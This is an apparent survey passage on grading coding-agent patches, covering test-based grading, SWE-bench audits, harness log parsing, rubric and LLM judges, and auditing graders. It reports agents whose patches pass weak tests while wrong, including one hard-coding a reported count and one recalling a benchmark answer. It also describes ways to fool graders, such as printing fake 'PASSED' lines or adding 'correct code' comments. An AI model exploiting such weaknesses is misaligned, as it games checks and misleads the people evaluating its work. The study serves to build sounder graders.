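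Similarity took little compute in this study, while the execution reward roughly doubled training time for two of the four models. The case for similarity is strongest where tests are unavailable. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends test results as the main reward for resolving issues whenever a repository has usable tests, with similarity only in a supporting role. For vulnerability repair, where usable tests are often missing, it accepts similarity as a main signal and suggests combining it with a verifier.

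### How closely passing patches follow the reference

Grading by resemblance assumes that successful patches stay close to the reference and unsuccessful ones don't. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check of this on 53 tasks from SGLang, a system for running language models. The reference patches are large, with a median of 553 changed lines in seven files. Hidden tests decide whether an agent's patch passes, without comparing it to the reference.

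The team compared the size of each agent's patch with the reference, file by file, and counted how many changed lines were missing or extra. These are the medians for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Missing lines, passing patches | Missing lines, failing patches | Extra lines, passing patches | Extra lines, failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64 | 356 | 82 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 651 | 54 | 58.5 |
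| Claude Sonnet 5 | 127 | 194 | 31 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 134 | 39 | 114 |
| Inkling S | 138.5 | 202 | 4.5 | 4 |

For all 11 models, the median failing patch was missing more lines than the median passing one, so a patch far smaller than the reference deserves suspicion. But the two groups contain different tasks, and if agents fail larger tasks more often, part of the gap may arise because those tasks have more lines to miss. Extra lines were a weaker sign of failure, and their number hardly differed between the groups for Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling S.

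These counts are cruder than a similarity score, because a patch with the right number of lines in the right files is counted as having no missing or extra lines, even if every line differs from the reference. But the counts still show how much a passing patch can differ from the developers' version. The median passing patch from Inkling S was missing 138.5 lines, while the median failing patch from Kimi K3 was missing 134, so a cutoff on missing lines that accepted the first would also accept the second.

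## What running the tests settles and what it misses

Researchers usually evaluate a grader that reads the diff by comparing its verdicts with test results, but audits in 2025 and 2026 found that tests reject many correct patches and accept many wrong ones.

### What a test run adds

A test for the weather program could start a local server that accepts connections but never answers, and then call `fetch`:

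```python
def test_fetch_gives_up(silent_server, monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(client, "API", silent_server)
    with pytest.raises(requests.Timeout):
        client.fetch("Oslo")
```

If the grader also stops any test after 30 seconds and counts it as failed, this test gives the right result for all ten timeout patches. It fails the patches with the unclosed bracket (j), the call under `if False:` (c) and `timeout=None` (d), and it passes the one that sets the default in another file (h).

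Running the tests shows whether the code loads, whether the program reaches the changed line, and what it does on the tested input. The first check alone can catch a bad patch, as in CodeTaste, where building the project exposed one that had satisfied 99% of the rules.

The result holds only for the input the test supplies. A patch with `timeout=0.001` also passes, though in real use almost every request would fail. A second test, with a server that answers after one second, would catch it.

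The test above takes ten seconds, so a developer might prefer a faster one that swaps `requests.get` for a stand-in and checks its arguments:

```python
@mock.patch("requests.get")
def test_fetch_passes_timeout(get):
    client.fetch("Oslo")
    get.assert_called_once_with(f"{client.API}/weather/Oslo", timeout=10)
```

This test rejects `timeout=0.001`, but it also rejects a default timeout set in another file, because `partial` stored the original function before the test replaced it. The test runs `fetch` but checks how it makes the request, so it misjudges much the same patches as a syntax-tree rule.

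### Tests that reject correct patches

The best-known evidence of false fails comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing those its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or task description in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

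In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation. For example, one task was to show Python's type hints in the diagrams that the code checker Pylint draws. The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. That name isn't in the task description, so a patch that draws the right diagrams without such a function fails with an import error before any test runs. A search of the diff for `def get_annotation` would wrongly reject the same patch.

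In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues with a single function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that a strong model often fails, and those are more likely to have bad tests. The engineers judged 82 tasks to be flawed, which is 16.4% of the 500. The full share could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362.

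Overly strict tests also favour models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of Django, the web framework used in the task.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Investigator agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. Both counts include tasks whose tests are too weak and tasks whose tests are too strict.

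Both audits relied on reviewers to decide whether a test was unfair. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which audited the training set SWE-Gym, also required an example of a reasonable patch that the tests rejected. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly rejecting a correct patch, each model wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail. The task counted as flawed if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it still judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the two models disagreed, they reviewed each other's patches.

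By this measure, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct fixes. Tasks that looked hard were flawed more often. In a sample of 512 tasks, flaws appeared in 74% of those a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Completing the descriptions made some of these tasks easy. For one task from the testing library Moto, adding a sentence raised the model's score from zero to seven out of eight.

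A flawed task can still accept some correct patches, so the share of flawed tasks doesn't measure how many correct patches fail. In one task from the data library pandas, the issue asks for a deprecation warning without specifying its text, but the test requires the developers' exact words. All eight patches in one batch added a warning. Two happened to use the required wording and passed, and four failed only this check. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the disputed assertions in 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and 30% of the previously failing patches then passed. Some of those may still be incorrect, since they had one check fewer to pass.

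Two researchers reviewed 45 of the flagged assertions without knowing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled the disputed detail. The 55% figure is therefore uncertain, but the problem would be small only if that figure were far too high.

### Tests that accept wrong patches

TestJack, a system for finding false passes, writes new tests for each patch that has passed the old ones. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe how one AI agent audits each passing attempt:

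1. It sets up three copies of the project, one with the agent's patch, one with the reference patch and one with neither.
2. It splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests cover.
3. It examines the patch for code that no test runs, for hard-coded answers and for ordinary bugs.
4. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The test has to fail with the agent's patch and pass with the reference patch.

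A second agent then decides whether the task description requires the behaviour each test checks, without inferring requirements from the reference patch. If it judges that at least one test checks required behaviour, the attempt counts as refuted.

The reference patch alone would be a poor guide to correctness, because a correct patch can behave differently from it in ways that don't matter. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared passing patches from three tools with the developers' fixes. Yao and colleagues report that, of the patches that behaved differently and went to manual review, only 28.6% were clearly wrong and most could not be judged either way.

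One task in TestJack's audit asked for a flag that reports whether a text window is following the newest entries, but did not specify the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. In that case, all 30 passing attempts returned true, while the reference patch returns false. TestJack treats such a mismatch as a fault in the description. It does not fail an attempt for skipping an unstated requirement if more than half of the models with passing attempts skip it.

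| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share refuted | Solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench (13 tasks) | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon (2 tasks) | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

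The overall 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 80% of the refuted attempts. Its developers had written the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests, but writing them carefully was evidently not enough.

The corrected rates could only go down, because the audit excluded failed attempts. Any correct patches among those would raise the true rate above 33.2%. The number of refutations also depends on how one reads the task descriptions. To save computation, one version of TestJack reuses each new test on every other attempt at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this version refuted 1,863 attempts, while the full audit refuted 1,265. The full audit confirmed only 49% of the refutations made by the reused tests. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions.

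Some of the false passes are clear-cut, though. One SWE-bench Pro task was to make the music server Navidrome store the paths of album images, which requires a new column in its database. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that uses the column but never created it. The patch passed the benchmark's only test for this task, which checks that the program finds the image files. That test ran only 6.7% of the lines the patch added.

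A grader that searched the diff for a database migration would have correctly failed the patch, because creating the column requires one. A migration is a small script that changes the database's structure. Deleting the migration from the reference patch and running the test would have revealed the test's weakness in advance, since the test would still have passed.

In another task, for the book catalogue Open Library, a function had to move readers' notes from one record to another and report how many it could not move. The test included one note that could not be moved. GPT-5.6 Sol's patch passed, but it reported 1 however many notes could not be moved. Yao and colleagues don't call this deliberate cheating, because the example in the task description mentions "one failure". But the patch also abandoned the whole move when it reached a note it could not move, leaving behind others that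 it could have moved.

Zhang and colleagues looked for false passes another way, by writing scripts that give the same output on the original code and the reference solution but a different output on the agent's patch, which shows that the patch has broken something. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong by this rule. Another 37.3% were undetermined, because no script had proved them wrong and the two models had not both judged them correct. The rule misses incomplete fixes that break nothing, so it should undercount wrong patches. But when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches it counted as wrong, one judged 10 of them incorrect and the other 12. The patches came from a 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model may have a different rate.

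### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study that held patches to a stricter standard than correctness. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model.

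The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

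The result for the human fixes shows that a rejected patch can still be correct. Some of the maintainers' objections were about the code's style or length. Others were that the patch did not solve the problem or broke something else, and only these point to false passes. The agents had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main lesson for someone building a grader is to decide what the score should measure. Tests can check whether a bug is gone, but maintainers also consider whether the code is worth keeping, which depends partly on its form.

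The study found little sign of false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding that at least 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed, because with only 27 issues, the true share of such issues could plausibly be as high as 19%. The two studies also counted different things, since OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct patch, and such tests don't reject every correct patch.

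### Text patterns inside the test harness

Execution-based grading does not do away with text patterns. The program that runs the tests, called a harness, has to find out which ones passed, and SWE-bench does this by searching the printed log with regular expressions. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that these searches often went wrong. For example, Django's log sometimes spreads a result over two lines:

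```
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

The second line starts with a comment from the test's author. SWE-bench's parser treated everything before "... ok" at the end of a line as the test's name, so it recorded a passing test called "Regression for #9362".

The mistake is often harmless because the parser reads the reference patch's log and the agent's log the same way, so the wrong names match. It can matter if two tests have the same comment, since the second result may overwrite the first. It can also matter if the parser misses a test altogether, because that test never gets onto the list of tests that must pass.

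Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser and found errors in the test lists of 54.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 54.7% of those in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset. Correcting the lists changed far fewer verdicts, exposing 79 wrong patches that had passed in Verified and 64 in Lite. Adding new tests written by a model brought the total to 345 wrong patches. Close rankings changed as a result. The top two agents on Verified had scored 55% and 54.2%, and both scored 53.6% after the correction.

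SWE-bench's *Harness API* documentation shows that the current code has several safeguards against misleading logs. According to a comment in the code, a patch "can print its own 'PASSED' lines", so the harness compares the log with the test command's exit status, a number that is normally zero only if everything went well. If the status is not zero but the log contains no failures, the patch doesn't pass. This check would miss a patch that printed false results and also forced the status to zero.

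For six JavaScript projects, the harness code has a more lenient rule that counts a required test as passed unless the log lists it as failed. Under that rule alone, if a browser failed to start, no tests would run or fail, so every patch would pass. To prevent this, the harness looks for a phrase such as "12 passing" when it can't read any individual results. It treats the run as invalid if the phrase is missing, but gives the patch a full pass if the phrase is there. In that case the verdict depends on a text pattern, even though the harness ran a command to test the program.

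A benchmark can also use pattern matching to choose which tests to run. SWE-bench separated tests from fixes by file path, and a harness can select test files in a similar way. It extracts the paths from the test patch's headers and leaves out files whose endings mark them as data or documentation. SWE-bench's list of these endings includes `.json`, `.png` and `.md`. This method takes little computation and usually finds the tests written for the fix. It misses older tests in files the pull request didn't change, and those may be the ones a bad patch breaks. In the Navidrome task, the project already had database tests that failed with the message "no such column: image_files", but the benchmark didn't run them.

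Some patches have no test result to compare with a pattern grader's verdict. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* lists a patch under "errors" if the harness could produce no result, for instance because the container did not start. A separate count covers likely infrastructure failures, which also appear under "unresolved" or "errors". If a pattern grader passed one of these patches, the listing is not evidence of a false pass.

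According to the guide, the harness can also return an outdated result, because it stores each result under the names of the run and the task. If someone edits a patch and grades it again under the same run name, the harness returns the old result without running anything.

### A run with no tests

A simple mistake in a harness can make every patch pass. Suppose it collects the test results in a list and then checks them like this:

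```python
passed = all(result == "PASSED" for result in results)
```

If no tests ran, the list of test results is empty, and Python's `all` returns `True` for an empty list. The test runner may not report a problem either. Before version 3.12, Python's standard runner printed "Ran 0 tests" and then "OK". A wrong path or a changed configuration file is enough to keep the tests from running.

SWE-bench also gives an empty list of required tests a score of 1. That makes sense for pass-to-pass tests, since some tasks, such as the Navidrome task, have none. An empty fail-to-pass list would be an error in the data, because no test would check whether the patch solved the problem.

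*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) describes a safeguard in its test harness. After the agent finishes, the harness restores any test files the agent edited and deletes any files the agent created where new tests belong. It then adds the hidden tests and uses pytest, a common Python test runner, to list the tests without running them. If pytest finds none, the patch fails.

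That check stops an empty run from passing, but not a run that finds only one of 60 tests. A harness should also compare the names of the tests that ran with the names it expected. Graders that read code instead of running it need a similar check. A security scanner that finds no files to scan will report no problems, and a rule that bans a certain call will pass a patch if the rule's file filter excludes every line.

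### What it means to agree with the tests

Suppose a pattern grader agrees with the tests on 90% of patches. To turn this into an error rate, one needs three quantities, each a share of all patches:

- d, the share on which the grader and the tests disagree, here 10%;
- e, the share on which the tests are wrong;
- b, the share on which the tests are wrong and the grader disagrees with them, which means that the grader is right.

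The grader is wrong when it disagrees with tests that are right, which happens on a share d − b of the patches, or agrees with tests that are wrong, which happens on e − b. Its error rate is therefore

error = d + e − 2b

On SWE-bench Pro, TestJack refuted 219 of all 1,462 attempts, so e is 15% if those are the tests' only errors. Since b can be anything from 0 to 10%, a grader with 90% agreement would then have an error rate between 5% and 25%. A grader that agreed with the tests on every patch would have an error rate of 15%.

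When the pattern and the tests come from the same pull request, b is likely to be small. In the Pylint task, a pattern that searched for `get_annotation` would give the same verdict as the tests on nearly every patch, partly because both would reject the same correct ones. In the Navidrome task, a pattern that required a migration would correctly reject GPT-5.6 Sol's patch, but the test passes that patch, so a comparison with the tests would record the rejection as a false fail.

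Reading the patches on which the grader and the tests disagree is enough to estimate b. Estimating e also requires checking a sample of the patches on which they agree, because the tests are wrong on some of those too.

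## Language models reading the patch when tests cannot be run

Many private and older projects have no working installation, or no tests that cover the change. A pattern check still works there, but it matches only the solutions its author thought of, while a language model can also judge patches that nobody anticipated. The simplest method is to show the model the task description and the diff and ask for a verdict. Because a diff shows so little of a project, newer methods have the model explore the repository first.

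### Scoring a patch against a rubric

A rubric is a checklist of weighted yes-or-no criteria. In the version that Raghavendra and colleagues introduced for coding agents, one agent explores the repository as it was before the change and writes the criteria, without seeing the reference patch. It gives each criterion a weight of 3 (must have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice to have). A second model, the judge, then reads the task description and the diff and marks each criterion as met or not. It cannot open the repository or run anything. The score of a patch p is the weighted share of criteria it meets:

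S(p) = Σ wᵢ sᵢ(p) / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ(p) is 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. A constructed rubric for the weather program might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Default in another file (h) | `timeout=None` (d) | Unclosed bracket (j) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request in `fetch` gets a 10-second limit, set anywhere | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `ping` keeps its 2-second limit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
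| `fetch` still returns the decoded reply | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The patch adds a test for the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 7/8 = 0.88 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 7/8 = 0.88 |

Every version of the text pattern rejected the patch that sets the default in another file, but that patch scores well here because the first criterion doesn't specify where to set the limit. The patch with `timeout=None` fixes nothing but gets half the points because it leaves the rest of the program alone. An empty patch would get the same score. The last column assumes that the judge overlooks the bracket, in which case a file that Python cannot load gets the same score as a correct fix.

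### How well rubric scores agree with tests

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, published in November 2026 by Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues at Faros AI, compares rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches that fifteen systems had submitted for SWE-bench Verified. About half of the patches had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one rubric per task, with a median of ten criteria, and GPT-5.4 scored the patches against the rubrics.

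The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a single task, it is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two passing patches score 0.9 and 0.6, and three failing ones score 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The passing patch scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

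The mean AUROC was 0.826 over the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The team had used 85 of the benchmark's 500 tasks to tune the prompt for writing rubrics, but the mean was slightly higher, at 0.838, on the others. Results varied a lot between tasks. The scores ranked every passing patch above every failing one on 27% of tasks and did no better than chance on 9%.

AUROC measures only how well the scores rank patches, and a grader that passes or fails patches also needs a cutoff. Gerek and colleagues don't propose one, and their figures show why it would be hard to choose. A cutoff of 0.739 would reject a quarter of the developers' own fixes. Even a cutoff of 0.836, the average score of a passing patch, would accept 17.9% of the patches that failed the tests. Rubric scores are therefore better suited to comparing patches for the same task than to deciding whether a patch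 is correct.

These scores may also be useful for comparing agents. Ranking the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches alone gave almost the same order as ranking them by share of tasks solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968 (1 means identical order). But these systems were easy to rank because they differed so much, solving between 25% and 79% of the tasks they attempted.

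In the same data, the weakest system's failing patches scored 0.480 lower on average than its passing ones, but the strongest system's scored only 0.062 lower. Flawed tests may have caused some of the strongest system's failures, and its passing and failing patches were for different tasks. Still, a strong agent's wrong patches probably look more like correct ones, so a judge that only reads the patches has less evidence to tell them apart.

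Gerek and colleagues list several limits of their study. Because tests only pass or fail a patch, they cannot show that a patch scoring 0.8 is closer to finished than one scoring 0.7, or that it meets 80% of the requirements. The team checked whether criteria and verdicts were correct only in individual cases, and could not rule out that the models remembered the published fixes. The study covers one benchmark, one programming language and one pair of models. The language may matter, because when Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, asked GPT-5.4 to judge patches directly, without a rubric, its AUROC was 0.759 on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.595 on a benchmark that covers several languages.

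### Defects the judge missed

The method also does not check that a patch builds or runs. One task was to make two functions in the astronomy library Astropy accept bytes as well as text. A patch made the requested change but also left a stray piece of a function signature, `**kwargs):`, in another file. Python could not import that file, so the tests never started. The patch scored 0.943. The stray line was in the diff, but no criterion covered whether the code was valid, and the judge marked every criterion about runtime behaviour as met.

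In a task from Django, the judge graded the same change inconsistently. The task was to change a default file permission from `None` to `0o644`, which takes one line in a settings file. Twelve systems made that change, and some also added documentation or tests. Four criteria depended only on the settings line, but the judge marked all four as met for five of the patches and none as met for the other seven. Among four patches that changed nothing else, three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

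A text search for `FILE_UPLOAD_PERMISSIONS = 0o644` among the added lines of the settings file passes all twelve patches. It also passes a thirteenth patch, which adds the new line near the top of the file but leaves the old line further down, where it sets the value back to `None`.

The judge sometimes detected a fault that the tests missed. In another Django task, a patch passed the tests but broke the grouping of database results for queries that set their own order. One criterion covered this fault, and the judge marked it unmet. The patch scored only 0.083, but most of the lost points came from other criteria, some of which required the developers' own mechanism or described behaviour that the patch did preserve.

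### Choosing among several patches

Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics for a task that needs no cutoff. A model attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 16 times, and the patch with the highest score became its answer. The table shows the share of tasks solved with different ways of choosing, for two models that wrote patches:

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
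| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By running tests that an agent wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a fix that an agent wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| By a model's direct verdict on each patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the benchmark's own tests (the upper limit) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics closed somewhat more than half of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one. Part of this gain came from exploring the repository, since the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 percentage points when the rubric's author saw only the task description.

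Running tests was less effective than reading the patch, perhaps because an agent had written the tests, and such tests can be wrong. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that for a small share of problems, up to 10% of the generated tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

Rubrics can also be wrong. The team looked at patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the criteria they failed. It classified 54% of these failures as useful, for instance because the patch had missed the cause of the bug. It attributed the other 46% to criteria that were redundant, too specific or otherwise unsuitable. GPT-5 had also graded the patches against these criteria, so this is not an independent check.

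In one of the useful cases, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure containing a small inset plot. The patch avoided the crash by reporting that the inset had zero size. The tests passed, but Matplotlib now ignored the inset when it calculated the saved figure's layout. The patch failed a criterion that required the inset to keep its size and position.

### Predicting test results without running them

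When tests exist but nobody can run them, a model can read them and predict the result. *Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with an agent that could read the repository, the patch and the test code, but could not run anything or see the reference patch.

The AGINT system makes the model fill in a structured record before it gives a verdict. For each test it examines, the model must predict a pass or a fail and cite a line of code that supports the prediction. An ordinary program, not a model, checks that the cited line exists and blocks any verdict that contradicts the record. If the model predicts any failure, it must reject the patch. To accept a patch, the model must also recheck its least certain prediction and account for the tests it did not trace.

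The researchers used 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of recent issues, and 200 from DeepSWE. Half the patches in each set had passed their tests. The DeepSWE patches came in pairs, one passing and one failing, written by the same agent for the same task. The error rates below are calculated from the published F1 and accuracy scores. Those for AGINT are approximate because its scores are averages of three runs.

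| Model and method | False passes, SWE-bench-Live | False fails, SWE-bench-Live | False passes, DeepSWE | False fails, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain agent | 55% | 6% | 60% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AGINT | 45% | 14% | 53% | 5% |
| GLM-5, plain agent | 84% | 6% | 94% | 9% |
| GLM-5, AGINT | 56% | 18% | 90% | 9% |

The plain agents accepted most of the wrong patches. AGINT made them more critical, but on SWE-bench-Live they also rejected more correct patches. With Claude Opus 4.8, overall accuracy there rose only from 69.5% to 70.8%, and He and colleagues claim no effect for that model. On the DeepSWE pairs, GLM-5's accuracy was close to chance with either method. The DeepSWE results are less certain because TestJack refuted many of the attempts that had passed that benchmark's tests.

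AGINT checks that the cited line exists, but not that the line supports what the model wrote about it.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* reports much better results for a similar method, in which the model follows a written template and traces each test through the code. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 93% of 200 patches correctly. But it had the reference patch to compare them with, and the patches were a random sample instead of closely matched pairs. He et al. tried the same kind of template with Claude Opus 4.8 and no reference patch, and its accuracy was about 69% on both of their datasets. The tasks were also different, so the missing reference patch may not explain the whole drop.

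### How a model's errors differ from a pattern's

A model's main advantage is that it can accept a correct patch that looks unfamiliar. Zeng and colleagues describe a Matplotlib patch that passed the tests but put its fix in a single expression, whereas the developers had used a new variable. Its text similarity to the reference patch was 0.468. The researchers' own verifier, a model that uses agents to answer questions about the repository before it scores a patch, gave it 0.996. Rubric grading still somewhat favors familiar code. In the Faros AI study, passing patches averaged 0.872 when they resembled the reference and 0.777 when they were written differently.

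Grading with a language model also costs more than a text search, which costs almost nothing. Gerek and colleagues paid about 25 cents per rubric and about half a cent per verdict. At those rates, grading 1,000 patches across 100 tasks would cost about $30, which is probably less than the cost of setting up the environments.

The same patch can get a different score on another run. When GPT-5.4 judged 400 patches five times each against fixed rubrics, 4.8% of its verdicts on individual criteria varied between runs. Letting it reason for longer raised this to 6.9% and used about ten times as many output tokens. Writing a new rubric had a larger effect than rerunning the judge, changing a patch's score by about 0.11 on average, so patches for the same task are best compared using the same rubric.

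Text that has no effect on the program can mislead both models and patterns. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, added the comment "correct code" to solutions of programming problems. This lowered the share of incorrect Python solutions that GPT-4o recognised as incorrect from 63.1% to 51.0%. Replacing the variable names with random letters instead lowered it to 55.4%. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Deleting comments before the model reads the diff is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the effect of variable names.

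The agent's record of its work can also influence a judge. A verifier in *R2E-Gym* chose patches that solved 42.8% of tasks when it could read this record, and 37.6% when it saw only the patches. The record evidently helped, but a judge that relies on it may also accept a wrong patch that the agent confidently describes as correct. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld such records from their judges for this reason.

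The hardest errors to avoid involve code that looks right because the reason it fails is somewhere else. In an example from *Agentic Code Reasoning*, a Django patch was supposed to print the last two digits of a year and did it like this:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

The patch calls `format` on a number, which would work with Python's built-in function. But the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date, so the line raises an error. A model reasoning without a template assumed the call used the built-in function and judged the patch equivalent to a working one. A text pattern or a simple syntax-tree rule written for this line would also accept the patch. The model found the error when a template required it to trace the call to its definition.

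### When combining them helps

Pattern checks and models are most useful together when each catches problems the other cannot detect. A syntax check needs no installed dependencies and would have caught the broken Astropy file before the model judged it. If the task is to remove every call to an outdated function, a model given only the diff cannot find calls in files the patch never touched, but a search of the patched repository can. The search cannot determine whether the replacements do the same job as the old calls, so the model can then assess that.

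Requiring a patch to pass both graders reduces false passes but adds false fails. Suppose a pattern passes 30% of wrong patches and a model passes 50%, and each fails 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, only 15% of wrong patches pass both, but 19% of correct patches fail at least one. Often the errors are not independent. For example, both graders could pass the patch with the wrong `format`, so requiring two passes would not catch it. A pattern should therefore reject a patch outright only when it checks something every correct patch must satisfy, such as valid syntax or a form that the instruction requires. A pattern that describes the expected solution can instead mark patches for closer review.

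Combining a model with even a limited test run may help more, because running code provides evidence that reading it does not. Raghavendra and colleagues found that rubric scores and agent-written tests together selected better patches than either did alone. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether code was secure with 61.16% accuracy from the source and 87.99% from records of the program running. If a project's full test suite won't run but the changed function can be called on its own, a record of that call is worth giving to the model.

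## Auditing a grader with patches of known correctness

A grader's author can find many of its errors before any agent uses it by grading patches already known to be correct or incorrect. Most authors at least check that the reference patch passes, but this is a weak test. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (2026), Shi, Sharma and colleagues had coding models write 603 graders for office tasks, and every grader gave the reference answer full marks. They then corrupted the most important number in the documents for 38 of the tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by at most 10.7%.

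A fuller audit has seven steps, based mainly on the method that Zhang and colleagues used in *Veritas*:

1. Grade the reference patch. It must pass.
2. Grade an empty patch, which changes nothing. It must fail.
3. Grade several near-misses, which are deliberately wrong patches that differ only slightly from a correct one. They must all fail.
4. Grade several equivalent patches, which are correct but written differently from the reference patch. They must all pass.
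5. Delete one check from the grader and grade all the patches again. At least one verdict must change. Put the check back and repeat this for each of the others.
6. Wherever a verdict differs from the expected one, read the patch and decide whether the grader or the patch is at fault.
7. Run the whole set three times. The verdicts must agree.

The second step is worth doing even if it seems obvious, because it can catch the kind of errors that forced Yin and colleagues to exclude three SWE-bench tasks. The log parser incorrectly parsed the characters `<-` as a test status, and an empty list of tests received full marks, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

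A failure in the first step can come from the auditor's own setup. Zhang and colleagues set aside 33 of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, because on their machines the environment did not build, or the reference solution failed or got no verdict.

The last step matters most for graders that run tests or call a model. Shi and colleagues gave their model-based judge three copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

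### Making near-misses and equivalent patches

The easiest way to make both kinds of patch is to edit the reference patch. Suppose the web shop accepts orders for more items than it has in stock. The reference patch has two hunks. One adds a function:

```python
def can_supply(item, quantity):
    return quantity <= in_stock(item)
```

The other calls it at the top of `place`, the function that handles an order:

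```python
    if not can_supply(order.item, order.quantity):
        raise OutOfStock(order.item)
```

One grader for this task is a text pattern that looks at the added lines, ignores comments, and requires `quantity <= in_stock(item)` on one line and `raise OutOfStock` on another. A second grader is a syntax-tree rule that requires `place` to contain an `if` statement that raises `OutOfStock`. Both pass the reference patch and fail an empty one. The table shows how they judge seven near-misses and four equivalent patches.

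| Change to the reference patch | Correct verdict | Text pattern | Syntax-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the hunk with `can_supply` | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| Drop the hunk in `place` | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Change `<=` to `<`, so nobody can buy the last mug | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| Delete the word `not` | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** |
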